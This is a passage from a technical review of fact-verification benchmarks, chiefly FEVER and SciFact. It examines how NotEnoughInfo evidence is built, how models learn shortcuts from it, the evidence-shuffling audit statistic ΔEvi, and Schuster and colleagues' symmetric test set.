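*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* extends this comparison by recording how each NEI example got its text, then training models on one kind of example and testing them on the others. The models never see that record. Most of the experiments use SciFact, where claims are checked against scientific abstracts, and fewer use FEVER.

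The F1 scores should be compared with that of a program that always answers NEI, which has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of NEI claims. If that share is a third, the program's NEI-F1 is 0.5.

On a subset of FEVER, the researchers tested simple readers with three kinds of NEI text. These are the NEI-F1 scores:

| Reader | NEI text in training | Tested on markers | Tested on near misses | Tested on random text |
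|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reader, claim and evidence | Markers | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Linear reader, claim and evidence | Near misses | 0.614 | 0.373 | 0.327 |
| Linear reader, claim and evidence | Random text | 0.237 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| TF-IDF, evidence only | Near misses | 0.826 | 0.313 | 0.274 |
| Length and word overlap only | Near misses | 0.772 | 0.406 | 0.536 |

The first row is expected for a linear reader. The marker occurs only with NEI claims, so a large weight on its words is enough to label them all correctly. When real text replaces the marker, those words disappear and the reader never predicts NEI.

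The other rows show that such simple readers are poor at recognising insufficient evidence, but they can't show which training text would be best for a stronger reader. The TF-IDF classifier trained on near misses scored 0.313 on near misses without the claim and 0.373 with it. A classifier given only the length of the evidence and its overlap with the claim scored 0.406, and the reader trained on random text scored 0.414. All four scores are below the 0.5 that a program would get on balanced labels by always answering NEI.

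The researchers describe FEVER as a limited control. They did not check its near misses by hand or repeat their main experiments on it, so the results for transformers come from SciFact.

There, they built five versions of the data. Each test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples, and only the NEI text changes. Besides markers and random text, the versions use:

- near misses, which rank high under the word-matching formula BM25 but do not settle the claim
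- passages from documents cited for the claim that leave out the decisive sentences
- sentences from predictable positions in a document, also without the decisive ones.

The table gives NEI-F1 for the transformer DeBERTa, averaged over training runs. Always answering NEI would score 0.513.

| NEI text in training | Markers | Fixed positions | Random text | Near misses | Cited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
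| Markers | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fixed positions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random text | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near misses | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited passages | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

DeBERTa scored 1.000 on markers but 0.000 on both near misses and cited passages in all five training runs, and so did two other transformers, RoBERTa and SciBERT. A transformer can compare the claim with the evidence, but this training did not require it to.

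DeBERTa trained on markers scored 0.947 on sentences from fixed positions, even though those sentences are real text. This is probably because it learned that short evidence means NEI. The study's average lengths imply that these sentences had about 22 tokens per example, compared with about 265 for the evidence of supported and refuted claims. Random text, near misses and cited passages all averaged at least 180 tokens.

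Another test fits this explanation. The researchers collected 114 short passages, averaging 24 tokens, that came from the right document but did not settle the claim. DeBERTa trained on markers labelled 89.8% of them NEI. SciBERT trained on sentences from fixed positions labelled all of them NEI, but this perfect recall meant very little, because the model was right on only 0.6% of the same claims when given the proper evidence. Length cannot explain every result, since SciBERT trained on markers labelled none of the short passages NEI.

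### Checking that the evidence really is insufficient

Near misses and cited passages are useful as simulated evidence only if they neither support nor refute the claim. Two annotators checked 250 of them from SciFact and found that 10.8% did support or refute their claim, in about equal numbers.

After setting aside examples whose claims also appeared in training, and those that were too far off topic to be a hard test, the researchers had 54 confirmed cases for testing DeBERTa:

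| NEI text in training | Labelled NEI | Labelled SUPPORTED | Labelled REFUTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Cited passages | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Random text | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Markers | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Fixed positions | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |

The model trained on markers gave NEI, the correct label, an average probability of 1.3% on these 54 cases and usually accepted the claim. It labelled none of them NEI. That result is compatible with a true recall of up to 6.6%, so the sample is large enough to establish the failure. It is too small to rank the two best kinds of training text, which differ by about one point.

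Mixing all five kinds in training raised recall on the 54 cases to 91.5%. With this training, NEI-F1 was about 0.80 on near misses and cited passages and 0.90 on the three easier kinds. Mixing the kinds helps a lot, but a single NEI score would still depend on how much easy text the test contains.

Language models can learn the same shortcut. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B with instructions alone, then fine-tuned it on 831 SciFact examples, 294 of them NEI, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Only the text of the NEI examples differed between versions of the training set.

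| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | NEI-F1, markers | NEI-F1, near misses and cited passages | Recall on the 54 confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% |
| Markers | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% |
| Near misses and cited passages | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% |
| All five kinds | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% |

The untrained model's 96.3% somewhat overstates its ability, because it answered NEI for 45.3% of the main test examples when only 34.5% were NEI. Still, it could distinguish related evidence from sufficient evidence fairly well, and training on fewer than 300 examples with markers was enough to undo this. Training on all five kinds lowered its share of NEI answers to 34.3% with little loss of recall.

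This evidence comes from one language model on one dataset. The researchers did not fine-tune a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, because its answers depended too much on the order of the labels in the prompt. But a developer who fine-tunes a language model on FEVER with empty NEI evidence has good reason to expect the same failure.

### What the ready-made versions of FEVER contain

Many researchers download a version of FEVER that already pairs each claim with text. The text paired with NotEnoughInfo claims differs between versions, and sometimes within a single version.

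The Hugging Face copy described earlier gives NEI claims an empty page name and the line number −1. A program that looks up evidence by page and line will find nothing for these claims. If it then passes an empty string to the reader model, it recreates the marker condition, perhaps without the developer noticing.

Hugging Face's *nli fever* presents the data as pairs of texts for natural language inference. It comes from the work of Nie and colleagues, so one would expect three to five retrieved sentences for each NEI claim. But of the first nine NEI records, seven have a single sentence on the right subject, such as the one about Ramis's occupations, and the other two, about Marilyn Monroe and the United Nations, have an empty evidence field. The release may have kept only sentences above a certain score, which left some claims with none. Nine records are too few to estimate how common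 empty fields are, but any model trained on this version can learn that an empty field means NEI.

In this version, a supported claim can appear in several records with different numbers of sentences. "Selena recorded music", for example, appears in 13 records, with 12 different selections of one to five sentences. The number of sentences could therefore help a reader tell supported claims from NEI claims.

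The conversion code on Hugging Face also reverses the usual column names. In natural language inference, the premise is normally the evidence and the hypothesis is the statement to be judged, but here the "premise" column holds the claim and the "hypothesis" column holds the evidence. A researcher who trains a "hypothesis-only" classifier on this version to measure cues in the claims will instead train it on the evidence alone.

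Hugging Face also hosts a version for label prediction alone, which researchers made for a 2020 paper on adversarial claims. Supported and refuted claims come with gold evidence that annotators selected, while NEI claims come with sentences retrieved by the system Christopher Malon entered in the 2018 competition. The retrieved sentences should be realistic examples of related but insufficient evidence, but a model might still learn to distinguish them from the annotators' selections.

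In Hugging Face's *FEVER DATA*, each of the first 14 NEI claims comes with one Wikipedia sentence. The sentences look like the results of a word search, and their quality varies widely:

| NEI claim | Sentence supplied |
|---|---|
| Kick-Ass is a horror film. | The film's opening sentence, which calls it a superhero black comedy |
| Thirteen was written by Nikki Reed in 2001. | A sentence saying that the script took six days to write |
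| Jimmy Carter was a king. | A line of election results for a candidate named Chevene King |
| Princess Margaret had at least three championships. | The first line of a page listing the meanings of "Princess Margaret" |
| Anne Bancroft was the winner of an Oscar. | A sentence saying that she won an Oscar |

The first two examples test well whether a model can recognise insufficient evidence. The Carter and Princess Margaret sentences are so uninformative that a model could reject them without understanding the claim. The Bancroft sentence supports its claim, so a model that correctly labels the claim as supported is marked wrong. An NEI score on this version combines all these cases.

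### What to report with an NEI score

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* ends with a checklist for datasets that have an NEI label. Applied to FEVER, and with the problems above in mind, a report should state:

- what text the NEI claims had in training and, separately, in testing, including the name of any ready-made version and the number of empty fields
- whether the supported and refuted claims had gold evidence or text from the same search as the NEI claims
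- the score of an evidence-only classifier and of a program that always answers NEI, on the same test set
- NEI precision and recall for each kind of text, with the share of NEI claims that the reader wrongly labelled SUPPORTED or REFUTED
- whether anyone checked that the NEI text leaves the claims unsettled, and on how many examples
- whether the reader was fine-tuned, and on what.

The first item also matters for overall accuracy, because NEI claims make up a third of the balanced test sets. In the 2026 audit, Shao describes FEVER as strongly evidence-sensitive but omits this item, even though one reader model in the audit predicted NEI for almost every claim once its evidence had been shuffled.

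## Exchanging evidence at random: the test that calls FEVER evidence-sensitive

Shao wrote the 2026 audit for a workshop on hypothesis testing at ICML, a machine learning conference. It mainly concerns benchmarks with "weak" labels, which come from rules of thumb (about the type of question, for instance) rather than from people who judged each item. A program could score well on such a benchmark by learning the rule, without reading any evidence. Shao includes FEVER, whose labels come from annotators, as a comparison.

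### Two statistics and a decision rule

Shao tests statistically whether a reader uses the evidence. The null hypothesis is that ΔEvi, the drop in the reader's accuracy when every item gets some other item's evidence, is zero. Shao shuffles the evidence eight times and averages the results.

After shuffling, the claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" might be paired with a sentence about the Academy Awards for *Schindler's List*, but the correct label for scoring is still REFUTED.

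The other statistic, the Metadata Prior Dominance Score (MPDS), leaves the evidence as it is. It compares the reader with a program that knows only a few features of each item, such as the type of question, and gives the most common label for those features:

MPDS = accuracy of the metadata program / accuracy of the reader

A value of 1 means that the metadata program does as well as the reader. Shao points out that the ratio confuses the strength of the metadata with the difficulty of the task, since two accuracies of 0.5 give the same result as two accuracies of 0.8. A corrected version subtracts the majority rate, m, from both:

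MPDS₊ = (accuracy of the metadata program − m) / (accuracy of the reader − m)

Shao built a synthetic version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, to show that neither MPDS nor MPDS₊ is enough. The synthetic dataset has a moderate MPDS of 0.643 and an MPDS₊ of only 0.03, so metadata hardly help, but its ΔEvi is zero. Shao found no natural benchmark with this pattern.

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained RoBERTa, a transformer much like BERT, on FEVER with and without evidence. The model labelled 88.93% of claims correctly with evidence and 61.50% from the claim alone. With the claim-only model in place of the metadata program, the ratio is 0.69, or 0.51 after subtracting chance. The claim alone can therefore account for about half of the reader's lead over chance. But the ratio would be the same whether the reader based those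 answers on the claim or on the evidence, which is why Shao changes the evidence as well.

The decision rule starts with a linear reader. If its ΔEvi is near zero, Shao repeats the test with transformers, because the linear reader may be too weak. If ΔEvi still stays near zero, that is a warning sign. A consistently positive ΔEvi rejects the null hypothesis, but only for the kinds of reader tested.

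### Results on FEVER, SNLI and HotpotQA

The table gives ΔEvi for the three real datasets. For SNLI, the inference dataset mentioned earlier, Shao shuffled the premises, which serve as evidence. The HotpotQA version combines real questions and Wikipedia text with labels assigned by a rule of thumb.

| Reader | FEVER | SNLI | Reconstructed HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.13 | −0.010 | near 0 |
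| BERT | 0.6813 | 0.3671 | at most 0.002 |
| DistilBERT | 0.6423 | 0.2954 | at most 0.002 |
| ELECTRA-small | 0.6428 | 0.2558 | at most 0.002 |
| SciBERT | 0.6580 | 0.2639 | – |
| SciBERT, second training run | 0.6338 | – | – |

SNLI shows why the rule calls for stronger models. The results from all four transformers show that SNLI's premises matter, but logistic regression alone would make them seem irrelevant.

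On HotpotQA, the near-zero results mean little, because 578 of the 600 test items have the same label and a model that saw only the question was right on 97.5%. After shuffling, 93% of items would still have evidence from an item with the same label, so even a model that always read the correct label from the evidence would have a ΔEvi of only about 0.07.

Shao calls FEVER a "positive control", which is a case where an effect is already known to exist, so a test that fails to detect it must be faulty. FEVER fits this description loosely, since Shao has no proof other than ΔEvi itself that readers use its evidence. A synthetic task in the style of TriviaQA, a question-answering dataset, is closer to a true control and has a ΔEvi of 0.808.

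The results are less precise than their four decimal places suggest. For the FEVER transformers, the standard deviation between shuffles was 0.0022 to 0.0042, but this measures only the variation due to shuffling. The two SciBERT runs differ by 0.024, and the choice of the 2,000 test items adds an uncertainty of roughly two points in either direction. Shao recommends at least 20 shuffles for future audits, but more shuffles would not reduce either of these larger sources of error.

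The null hypothesis can still be rejected, because accuracy on FEVER clearly depends on which evidence the transformers are given. It is harder to say what a drop of 63 to 68 points implies about reading.

### What the readers did with shuffled evidence

Shao reports that the FEVER model abstained on 1,980 to 1,994 of the 2,000 items in each of the eight shuffles. Shao does not define abstaining, but NEI is the only FEVER label that fits.

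After shuffling, NEI is nearly always the sensible answer, because a sentence about the Academy Awards doesn't settle where Kauai is. The scoring still uses the original labels, so a model that read the evidence perfectly would be marked wrong on most supported and refuted claims.

Let n be the share of NEI claims in the test sample and a the reader's accuracy on the other claims with proper evidence. Suppose that the reader recognises every NEI claim and answers NEI whenever the evidence belongs to another claim. Then:

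accuracy with proper evidence = n + (1 − n)a

accuracy with shuffled evidence = n

ΔEvi = (1 − n)a

For such a reader, ΔEvi equals its ordinary accuracy on supported and refuted claims multiplied by those claims' share of the sample. The size of the gap therefore gives no more information than that accuracy about how the reader reaches its answers.

The abstentions are more informative. A model that used only the claim would give the same answers before and after shuffling. A model that used only the evidence would give the same set of answers, attached to different claims, so its number of NEI answers would not change. Since shuffling could not make NEI answers rise to 99% in either case, the tested model must have responded to the combination of claim and evidence. The simplest signal it could have used is that the two are about different subjects.

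### Which claims were in the sample

Converting ΔEvi back to accuracy requires n, but Shao doesn't give the label mix of the 2,000 items or the source of the text for NEI claims. Neither the paper nor Shao's page on the conference site links to code that would supply these details. The published numbers do narrow the possibilities.

Suppose the sample was balanced, with 666 or 667 NEI claims. A model that answered NEI on at least 1,980 items would get at least 646 of them right, or 32.3%. Adding BERT's gap of 68.1 points would put its accuracy with proper evidence at 100.4% or more, which is impossible. Shao doesn't say which model produced the abstention counts, so this rules out a balanced sample only if BERT abstained about as often as that model did.

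The other transformers would also have needed improbably high accuracy. If they abstained equally often, DistilBERT and ELECTRA-small would have had to label at least 96.5% of a balanced sample correctly. The larger RoBERTa correctly labelled 92.24% of supported and refuted claims when Thorne and Vlachos trained it on only those two labels. Even if it also recognised every NEI claim, its accuracy on a balanced sample would be 94.8%.

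A sample with the proportions of FEVER's training set fits much better. NEI claims make up 24.5% of that set, so dividing each gap by 0.755 gives the accuracy on supported and refuted claims: 90% for BERT, 87% and 84% for the two SciBERT runs, and 85% for both DistilBERT and ELECTRA-small. These figures are believable for models given gold evidence. They are also minimums, because a model that mislabeled some NEI claims would need higher accuracy on the rest to reach the same gap.

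### A reader that only checks the topic

Consider an invented reader that never uses what the evidence says about its subject. It follows two rules:

- If the evidence is about a different subject from the claim, answer NEI.
- Otherwise, ignore the evidence and guess SUPPORTED or REFUTED from the wording of the claim.

Let c be the accuracy of its guesses on supported and refuted claims. If all NEI claims come with off-topic text, such as random Wikipedia sentences, the reader gets every one of them right. After shuffling, it answers NEI throughout. Its gap is therefore the one derived above, with c in place of a:

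ΔEvi = (1 − n)c

With n = 1/3 and c = 0.75, accuracy falls from 83.3% to 33.3%, so ΔEvi is 0.50, larger than for any of the SNLI transformers. Shao's decision rule would classify this reader as evidence-sensitive, even though it cannot detect that a sentence placing Kauai in Hawaii contradicts the claim about Fiji.

If the NEI text is on topic, the reader guesses SUPPORTED or REFUTED for every NEI claim. It therefore gets all of these claims wrong with the proper text and right after shuffling, which shrinks its gap to (1 − n)c − n, or 0.17 in the example.

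Whether the audit rules out this shortcut therefore depends on the label mix, the source of the NEI text, and how well a model can guess the label from the claim alone. Thorne and Vlachos measured the last of these: their claim-only RoBERTa was right on 79.09% of claims when they left NEI claims out of both training and testing.

That figure needs adjusting for a sample with training proportions, in which 73% of the supported and refuted claims are supported. Assuming the test claims were balanced, as FEVER's development sets are, 79.09% is the average of the model's accuracies on supported and refuted claims. Guessing would do best on the training proportions if the model scored 100% on supported claims and 58.2% on refuted ones, which would raise c to 0.887.

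| Sample | c | ΔEvi, NEI text off topic | ΔEvi, NEI text on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced labels | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Balanced labels | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Training proportions | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Training proportions, most favourable case | 0.887 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The gaps in the audit range from 0.63 to 0.68. If the NEI text was on topic, the invented reader can't produce gaps nearly that large, whatever the label mix. It also can't produce gaps that large if the sample was balanced, but the abstention counts make a balanced sample unlikely.

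The remaining case is a sample with training proportions and off-topic NEI text. BERT's 0.6813 exceeds the limit for guessing by less than the sampling error, and the other four results are below the limit. The limit is generous, but even a less extreme split of 93% on supported claims and 65% on refuted ones gives the invented reader a gap of about 0.65, which is larger than the gap in three of the five transformer runs. In this case the audit can't distinguish these runs from a topic check combined with a good guess.

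In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, DeBERTa learned to check little more than the topic when its NEI training examples used random text as evidence. Shuffling would give such a model a large ΔEvi, because shuffled evidence is the kind of text it learned to label NEI.

Leaving out the NEI claims gives better evidence that transformers use more than the topic of FEVER's evidence. Every remaining claim has gold evidence about the right subject, so checking whether the topics match doesn't help predict the label. In Thorne and Vlachos's two-label test, adding the evidence raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 79.09% with the claim alone to 92.24%, removing 63% of its errors. Topic matching can't explain this gain, though some of it could come from label information in the evidence text itself.

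By the same figures, little of ΔEvi depends on using the evidence to decide between SUPPORTED and REFUTED. On a balanced sample with off-topic NEI text, a reader with 92.24% accuracy on supported and refuted claims would have a gap of 0.61, and the invented reader, with 79.09%, would have a gap of 0.53. Only about 9 points of the larger gap would come from using the evidence this way.

### Why the gaps on FEVER and SNLI are hard to compare

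FEVER's gaps are roughly twice as large as SNLI's. ΔEvi depends partly on what a model does when the evidence makes no sense, so the larger gaps don't mean that FEVER models use the evidence twice as much.

RoBERTa's accuracy of 88.93% on FEVER can illustrate this. If it answered NEI for all shuffled evidence in a balanced sample, its accuracy would fall to 33.3% and ΔEvi would be 0.56. If it relied on the claim instead and did as well as the claim-only version, its accuracy would fall only to 61.50% and ΔEvi would be 0.27. Its answers with the proper evidence would be the same in both cases. The lower ΔEvi is within the range Shao found for SNLI, where models may have relied more on the hypothesis when the premise did not fit. Shao doesn't report which labels those models chose after shuffling.

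Shuffling is an older technique than the audit. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, used it on models that answer questions about pictures, pairing each question with a random picture from the test set. They found that newer and more accurate models often depended less on the picture than earlier ones. To make results comparable between tasks, they divide the drop in accuracy by the largest gain a model could make over always giving the most common label:

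adjusted gap = ΔEvi / (1 − majority rate)

The adjusted gap can exceed 1 only if accuracy with shuffled input is below the majority rate. Gat and colleagues considered this unlikely, and it never happened in their experiments. It probably did happen on FEVER. If the sample has the training set's label proportions, the majority rate is 55% and BERT's adjusted gap is 1.51. A model that always answers NEI scores lower on such a sample than one that always answers SUPPORTED. Shuffling the evidence therefore removes useful information and also gives the model a good reason to choose a label that the scoring counts as wrong.

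### What the linear reader's 0.13 points to

Logistic regression should not be able to notice a change of subject if, as described earlier, it adds up separate contributions from the claim and the evidence. Take two claims, A and B, with evidence a and b, and let T be the total that the reader computes for any one label. Then:

T(A, a) + T(B, b) = T(A, b) + T(B, a)

Both sides contain the same four contributions, so the reader can't give both matching pairs a higher total than both mismatched ones. It therefore has no general way to represent that two texts belong together. Shuffling the evidence across a whole dataset doesn't change the average total for each label.

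Accuracy can still fall if the evidence text carries information about the label. Suppose that certain words are more common in the evidence for refuted claims. With proper evidence, these words raise the REFUTED total where REFUTED is correct. After shuffling, they raise it for claims with any label. (A less direct route also exists. A word in the evidence can offset a misleading weight on the same word in the claim, and shuffling undoes that correction.)

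The text supplied for NEI claims is an obvious place to look for such information. Imagine a reader that recognises this text perfectly by its form, answers NEI whenever it sees it and otherwise guesses from the claim with accuracy c. With proper evidence, its accuracy is n + (1 − n)c. After shuffling, a claim gets NEI text with probability n, so accuracy falls to n² + (1 − n)²c. The difference is:

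ΔEvi = n(1 − n)(1 + c)

This is 0.39 for n = 1/3 and c = 0.75, and 0.33 with training proportions and c = 0.79. The observed 0.13 is much smaller, so a partial cue in the NEI text would be enough to produce it. Differences between the evidence for supported and refuted claims could also contribute.

SNLI provides a check on this explanation. SciBERT was right on only 33.65% of SNLI items when Shao gave it only the premise, which is about chance for three labels. A purely additive reader should have a ΔEvi near zero on such data, and logistic regression's was −0.010. If logistic regression could compare the two sentences, it should have gained from the premises, as the transformers did. This suggests that it was close to additive, at least if Shao used the same kind of features for both datasets.

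Shao describes those features only as "TF-IDF+LR". The argument holds if the program computed separate word weights for the claim and the evidence. If it joined the texts first, it could have allowed a weak comparison between them, because TF-IDF programs commonly rescale each text's list of word weights to a length of 1.

For example, take a claim and an evidence sentence of four equally weighted words each. If they share no words, the joined text has eight words with a count of 1, each with a rescaled weight of 1/√8, or 0.354. If they share all four, each word has a count of 2 and a weight of 2/√16, or 0.5. The weights add up to 2.83 in the first case and 2 in the second, so a linear model could partly detect missing overlap. A feature that directly counted shared words would make this easier.

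An evidence-only classifier would test the explanation directly. Shao reports results for one on SNLI but not on FEVER. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* includes one for FEVER but reports only its NEI-F1, which does not show whether the evidence text also helps to separate supported from refuted claims.

Evidence text can give away the label in other datasets. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) found that an evidence-only BERT did much better than a claim-only one on claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Some of the evidence snippets leaked information about the fact-checkers' verdict. FEVER's evidence sentences come from Wikipedia pages that existed before the claims, so they can't contain a verdict. Any cue must come from which sentences the annotators selected or, for NEI claims, which have no annotated evidence,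 from how a researcher chose sentences to use instead.

Exchanging evidence only between claims with the same label could also separate the explanations. *SHAPE* (2022), a study of models with several kinds of input, measures same-label and different-label exchanges separately because their effects can be opposite and cancel out in the average. On FEVER, a supported claim would get the evidence of another supported claim. That evidence would still carry any general signs of SUPPORTED, so a model that relied on those signs would lose little accuracy, while a model that checked the topic would wrongly answer NEI. If logistic regression's gap disappeared under same-label exchanges while BERT's remained, that would support the account given here.

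### Removing and swapping evidence for language models

Besides the removal test described earlier, Chen and Li tried several changes to the evidence and the prompt on 64 FEVER claims. They ran Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them on FEVER, though the models may have seen its claims in their original training. The table shows how often each model kept its original answer.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
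|---|---|---|
| Same evidence in a different order | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| Answer codes A, B and C assigned to different labels | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| Evidence from another claim | 53.9% | 53.5% |

Swapping the evidence changed 46.1% of Qwen's answers. But reordering the same sentences changed 17.9%, even though their order should not matter to a verdict. The content of the evidence therefore explains only part of the 46.1%.

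Llama's result is even harder to interpret, because reassigning the answer codes changed 47.3% of its answers, slightly more than swapping the evidence did (46.5%). Without a comparison of this kind, a test that counts changed answers can't distinguish sensitivity to evidence from a model's general instability. ΔEvi is partly protected from this problem because it measures accuracy. If a change made some answers right and an equal number wrong, ΔEvi would be zero.

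A model that reads the evidence can still keep its answer after a swap. If foreign evidence always made Qwen answer NEI, its answer would stay the same on every claim that it had first labelled NEI. Agreement should then be higher on datasets with more NEI claims, and it was. Qwen kept 36.5% of its answers on FEVEROUS, where 1.6% of the tested claims were NEI, 53.9% on FEVER (39.1% NEI) and 78.5% on SciFact (83.9% NEI). Llama's figures rise in the same order. Chen and Li don't list the labels that the models gave after a swap, so this explanation remains an inference.

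Another experiment makes this more plausible. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* reports that an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered NEI almost every time on SciFact, both when the evidence was shuffled and when it was removed. The difference between those two changes matters a great deal when testing whether a model can judge evidence.

Removing evidence also shows how much an accuracy gap can depend on instructions. In Chen and Li's sample, 39 of the 64 FEVER claims were supported or refuted. Qwen labelled 78.8% of these correctly with complete gold evidence and none correctly without evidence, because it then always answered NEI. If it also labelled all the NEI claims correctly, its gap over the whole sample would be 0.61 × 0.788, or 0.48.

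With gold evidence, Llama was right on only 44.2% of the same 39 claims, so the same calculation gives it a gap of 0.27. Llama also almost never chose SUPPORTED or REFUTED without evidence, so its smaller gap comes from worse answers when it had the evidence. Ranking the two models by this gap would wrongly suggest that they differ in how much they depend on evidence.

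## Changing the evidence while the claim stays the same

Changing a fact in the evidence without changing its subject is a harder test than swapping in random evidence, because checking the topic no longer helps. If an edit changes "English actor" to "American actor" in a sentence about Tim Roth, the correct label for the claim that he is English changes from SUPPORTED to REFUTED.

### Blocks of four

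Schuster and colleagues built a test set of this kind in 2019, after finding how well a model could predict labels from the claim alone. They took a FEVER claim with its gold evidence, then wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence about a contrary fact. Pairing each claim with each sentence gives a block of four examples:

| | Evidence calls him an English actor and director | Evidence calls him an American actor and director |
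|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor. | SUPPORTED (the original FEVER pair) | REFUTED |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor. | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |

Each claim and each evidence sentence occurs once with each label, so no phrase in either text can predict the label by itself. A model that sees only the claim or only the evidence, and chooses between the two labels, gets exactly two of the four pairs right.

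A linear reader that adds separate contributions from the two texts can label at most three of the four pairs correctly. To label all four correctly, it would have to favour SUPPORTED for both pairs on one diagonal of the table and REFUTED for both pairs on the other, so the two diagonals would have different totals. The equation in the previous section shows that their totals are equal.

The full set has 956 pairs made from 239 originals, 99 supported and 140 refuted. The researchers left out NEI because such examples are easy to produce. Two people labelled a random sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so a careful reader should score far above chance.

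The table compares accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims with accuracy on the new set. ESIM is a pre-transformer neural network that compares two sentences, and NSMN, which won the 2018 competition, is a variant of it.

| Reader | FEVER development claims | Symmetric test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | 23.1 |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 24.9 |
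| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 27.9 |

### What an accuracy of 58% means

These scores are only slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss, but the right comparison depends on which pairs they cover. The paper's introduction gives 58.7% as NSMN's score on the symmetric test set, while the results table refers to the "generated" pairs, which would exclude the 239 originals and leave 717.

Later figures show that 717 is correct. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) reports accuracies of 57.60% and 66.25% on the set. These match 413 and 475 correct answers out of 717, but no whole number out of 956 gives either percentage. In the online repository for the data, Schuster, Shah and colleagues also label their results as covering the generated pairs.

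Leaving out the original pairs changes a claim-only reader's score. Suppose it answers SUPPORTED to the claim that Roth is English. That answer is right for the original pair, which doesn't count, and wrong for the pair whose evidence calls him American. Of the two pairs with the other claim, the reader gets one right whatever it answers. It therefore gets one of the three remaining pairs right. A reader that was wrong on the original pair would get two of the three right.

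If p is the share of originals that a claim-only reader gets right, then:

accuracy on the new pairs = (2 − p) / 3

| Claim-only reader | Originals | New pairs | All 956 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every original | 100% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Always answers SUPPORTED | 41.4% | 52.9% | 50% |
| Wrong on every original | 0% | 66.7% | 50% |

The same formula applies to a model that sees only the evidence. The researchers chose only original pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, so if it had ignored either text, it would have scored 33.3% on the new pairs. It scored 58.7%, which works out to 69.0% on all 956 pairs, compared with 50% if it had ignored either text.

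If NSMN read some blocks perfectly and judged the others from the claim alone, it would get all three new pairs right in each block it read and one right in each of the others. An accuracy of 58.7% would then mean that it read about 38% of the blocks. Real errors are unlikely to divide so neatly, but the score clearly shows that NSMN made some use of the evidence.

BERT's accuracy on the originals isn't published. If it matched the 86.2% on development claims, BERT would be right on about 65% of all 956 pairs, again well above 50% and well below the 94% on which people agreed with the labels.

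### Objections to the symmetric set

Choosing originals that NSMN had labelled correctly could have made the test unfairly hard for NSMN. If a cue in the claim helped NSMN with the original, the same cue misleads it when the evidence changes. With two labels, the claim-only RoBERTa described earlier was right on 79% of claims. A claim-only model with that accuracy on the originals would score 40.3% on the new pairs, and one that was right on every original would score 33.3%. Selecting the originals this way could therefore lower a claim-only model's score by an estimated 7 points, much less than NSMN's drop of 23. ESIM and BERT dropped at least as far as NSMN, although the researchers did not select the originals by these models' answers.

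The invented evidence raises a different problem, because Tim Roth is English and a model that has learned this might discount a sentence calling him American. But FEVER's labels depend on the evidence, and facts can change. Schuster and colleagues cite the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. A system that consulted her updated page should have changed its answer.

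Stored knowledge probably explains little of the drop in the 2019 models. BERT had been trained on Wikipedia before it was trained on FEVER, while ESIM started only from word vectors, yet their drops differed by just 3 points. A wrong answer on such a pair would be harder to interpret for a large language model, which has much more stored knowledge. The model could have failed to read the sentence, or read it but answered from stored knowledge instead.

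Some labels are debatable. Evidence that calls Roth an English actor does not refute the claim that he is American under the reasoning that made "Shakira is Canadian" an NEI claim. A model that followed this reasoning would lose credit on two of the four pairs. The two people who checked the sample could answer NEI but rarely disagreed with the intended labels, so this problem probably affects only a small part of the set.

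The design also doesn't prevent a model from succeeding by matching words between the claim and the evidence. In the Roth block, a program could get all four pairs right without understanding the sentences if it answered SUPPORTED when the nationality in the claim also appears in the evidence and REFUTED otherwise. Word matching also solves a block about whether the television network Telemundo broadcasts in English or Spanish. It fails on half of another block, where the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers shares more words with the sentence that refutes it.

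A model trained on FEVER could plausibly use word matching as a shortcut. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) report in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* that supported claims share 69% of their words with the evidence, compared with 59% for refuted claims and 54% for NEI claims. The symmetric set can therefore show that a model responds to the combination of claim and evidence, but the model may need only a simple comparison of the two to get some answers right.

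### Training models to rely less on the claim

If a model relies on phrases in the claim because they work during training, one remedy is to make them stop working. Schuster and colleagues gave each training example a weight of 1 + α, where α is zero or positive. They chose the weights to make the labels as even as possible among the claims that contain each phrase, with a penalty for large weights. In symbols, the weighted share of label c among the claims that contain phrase w is:

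share(c, w) = total weight of claims with w and label c / total weight of claims with w

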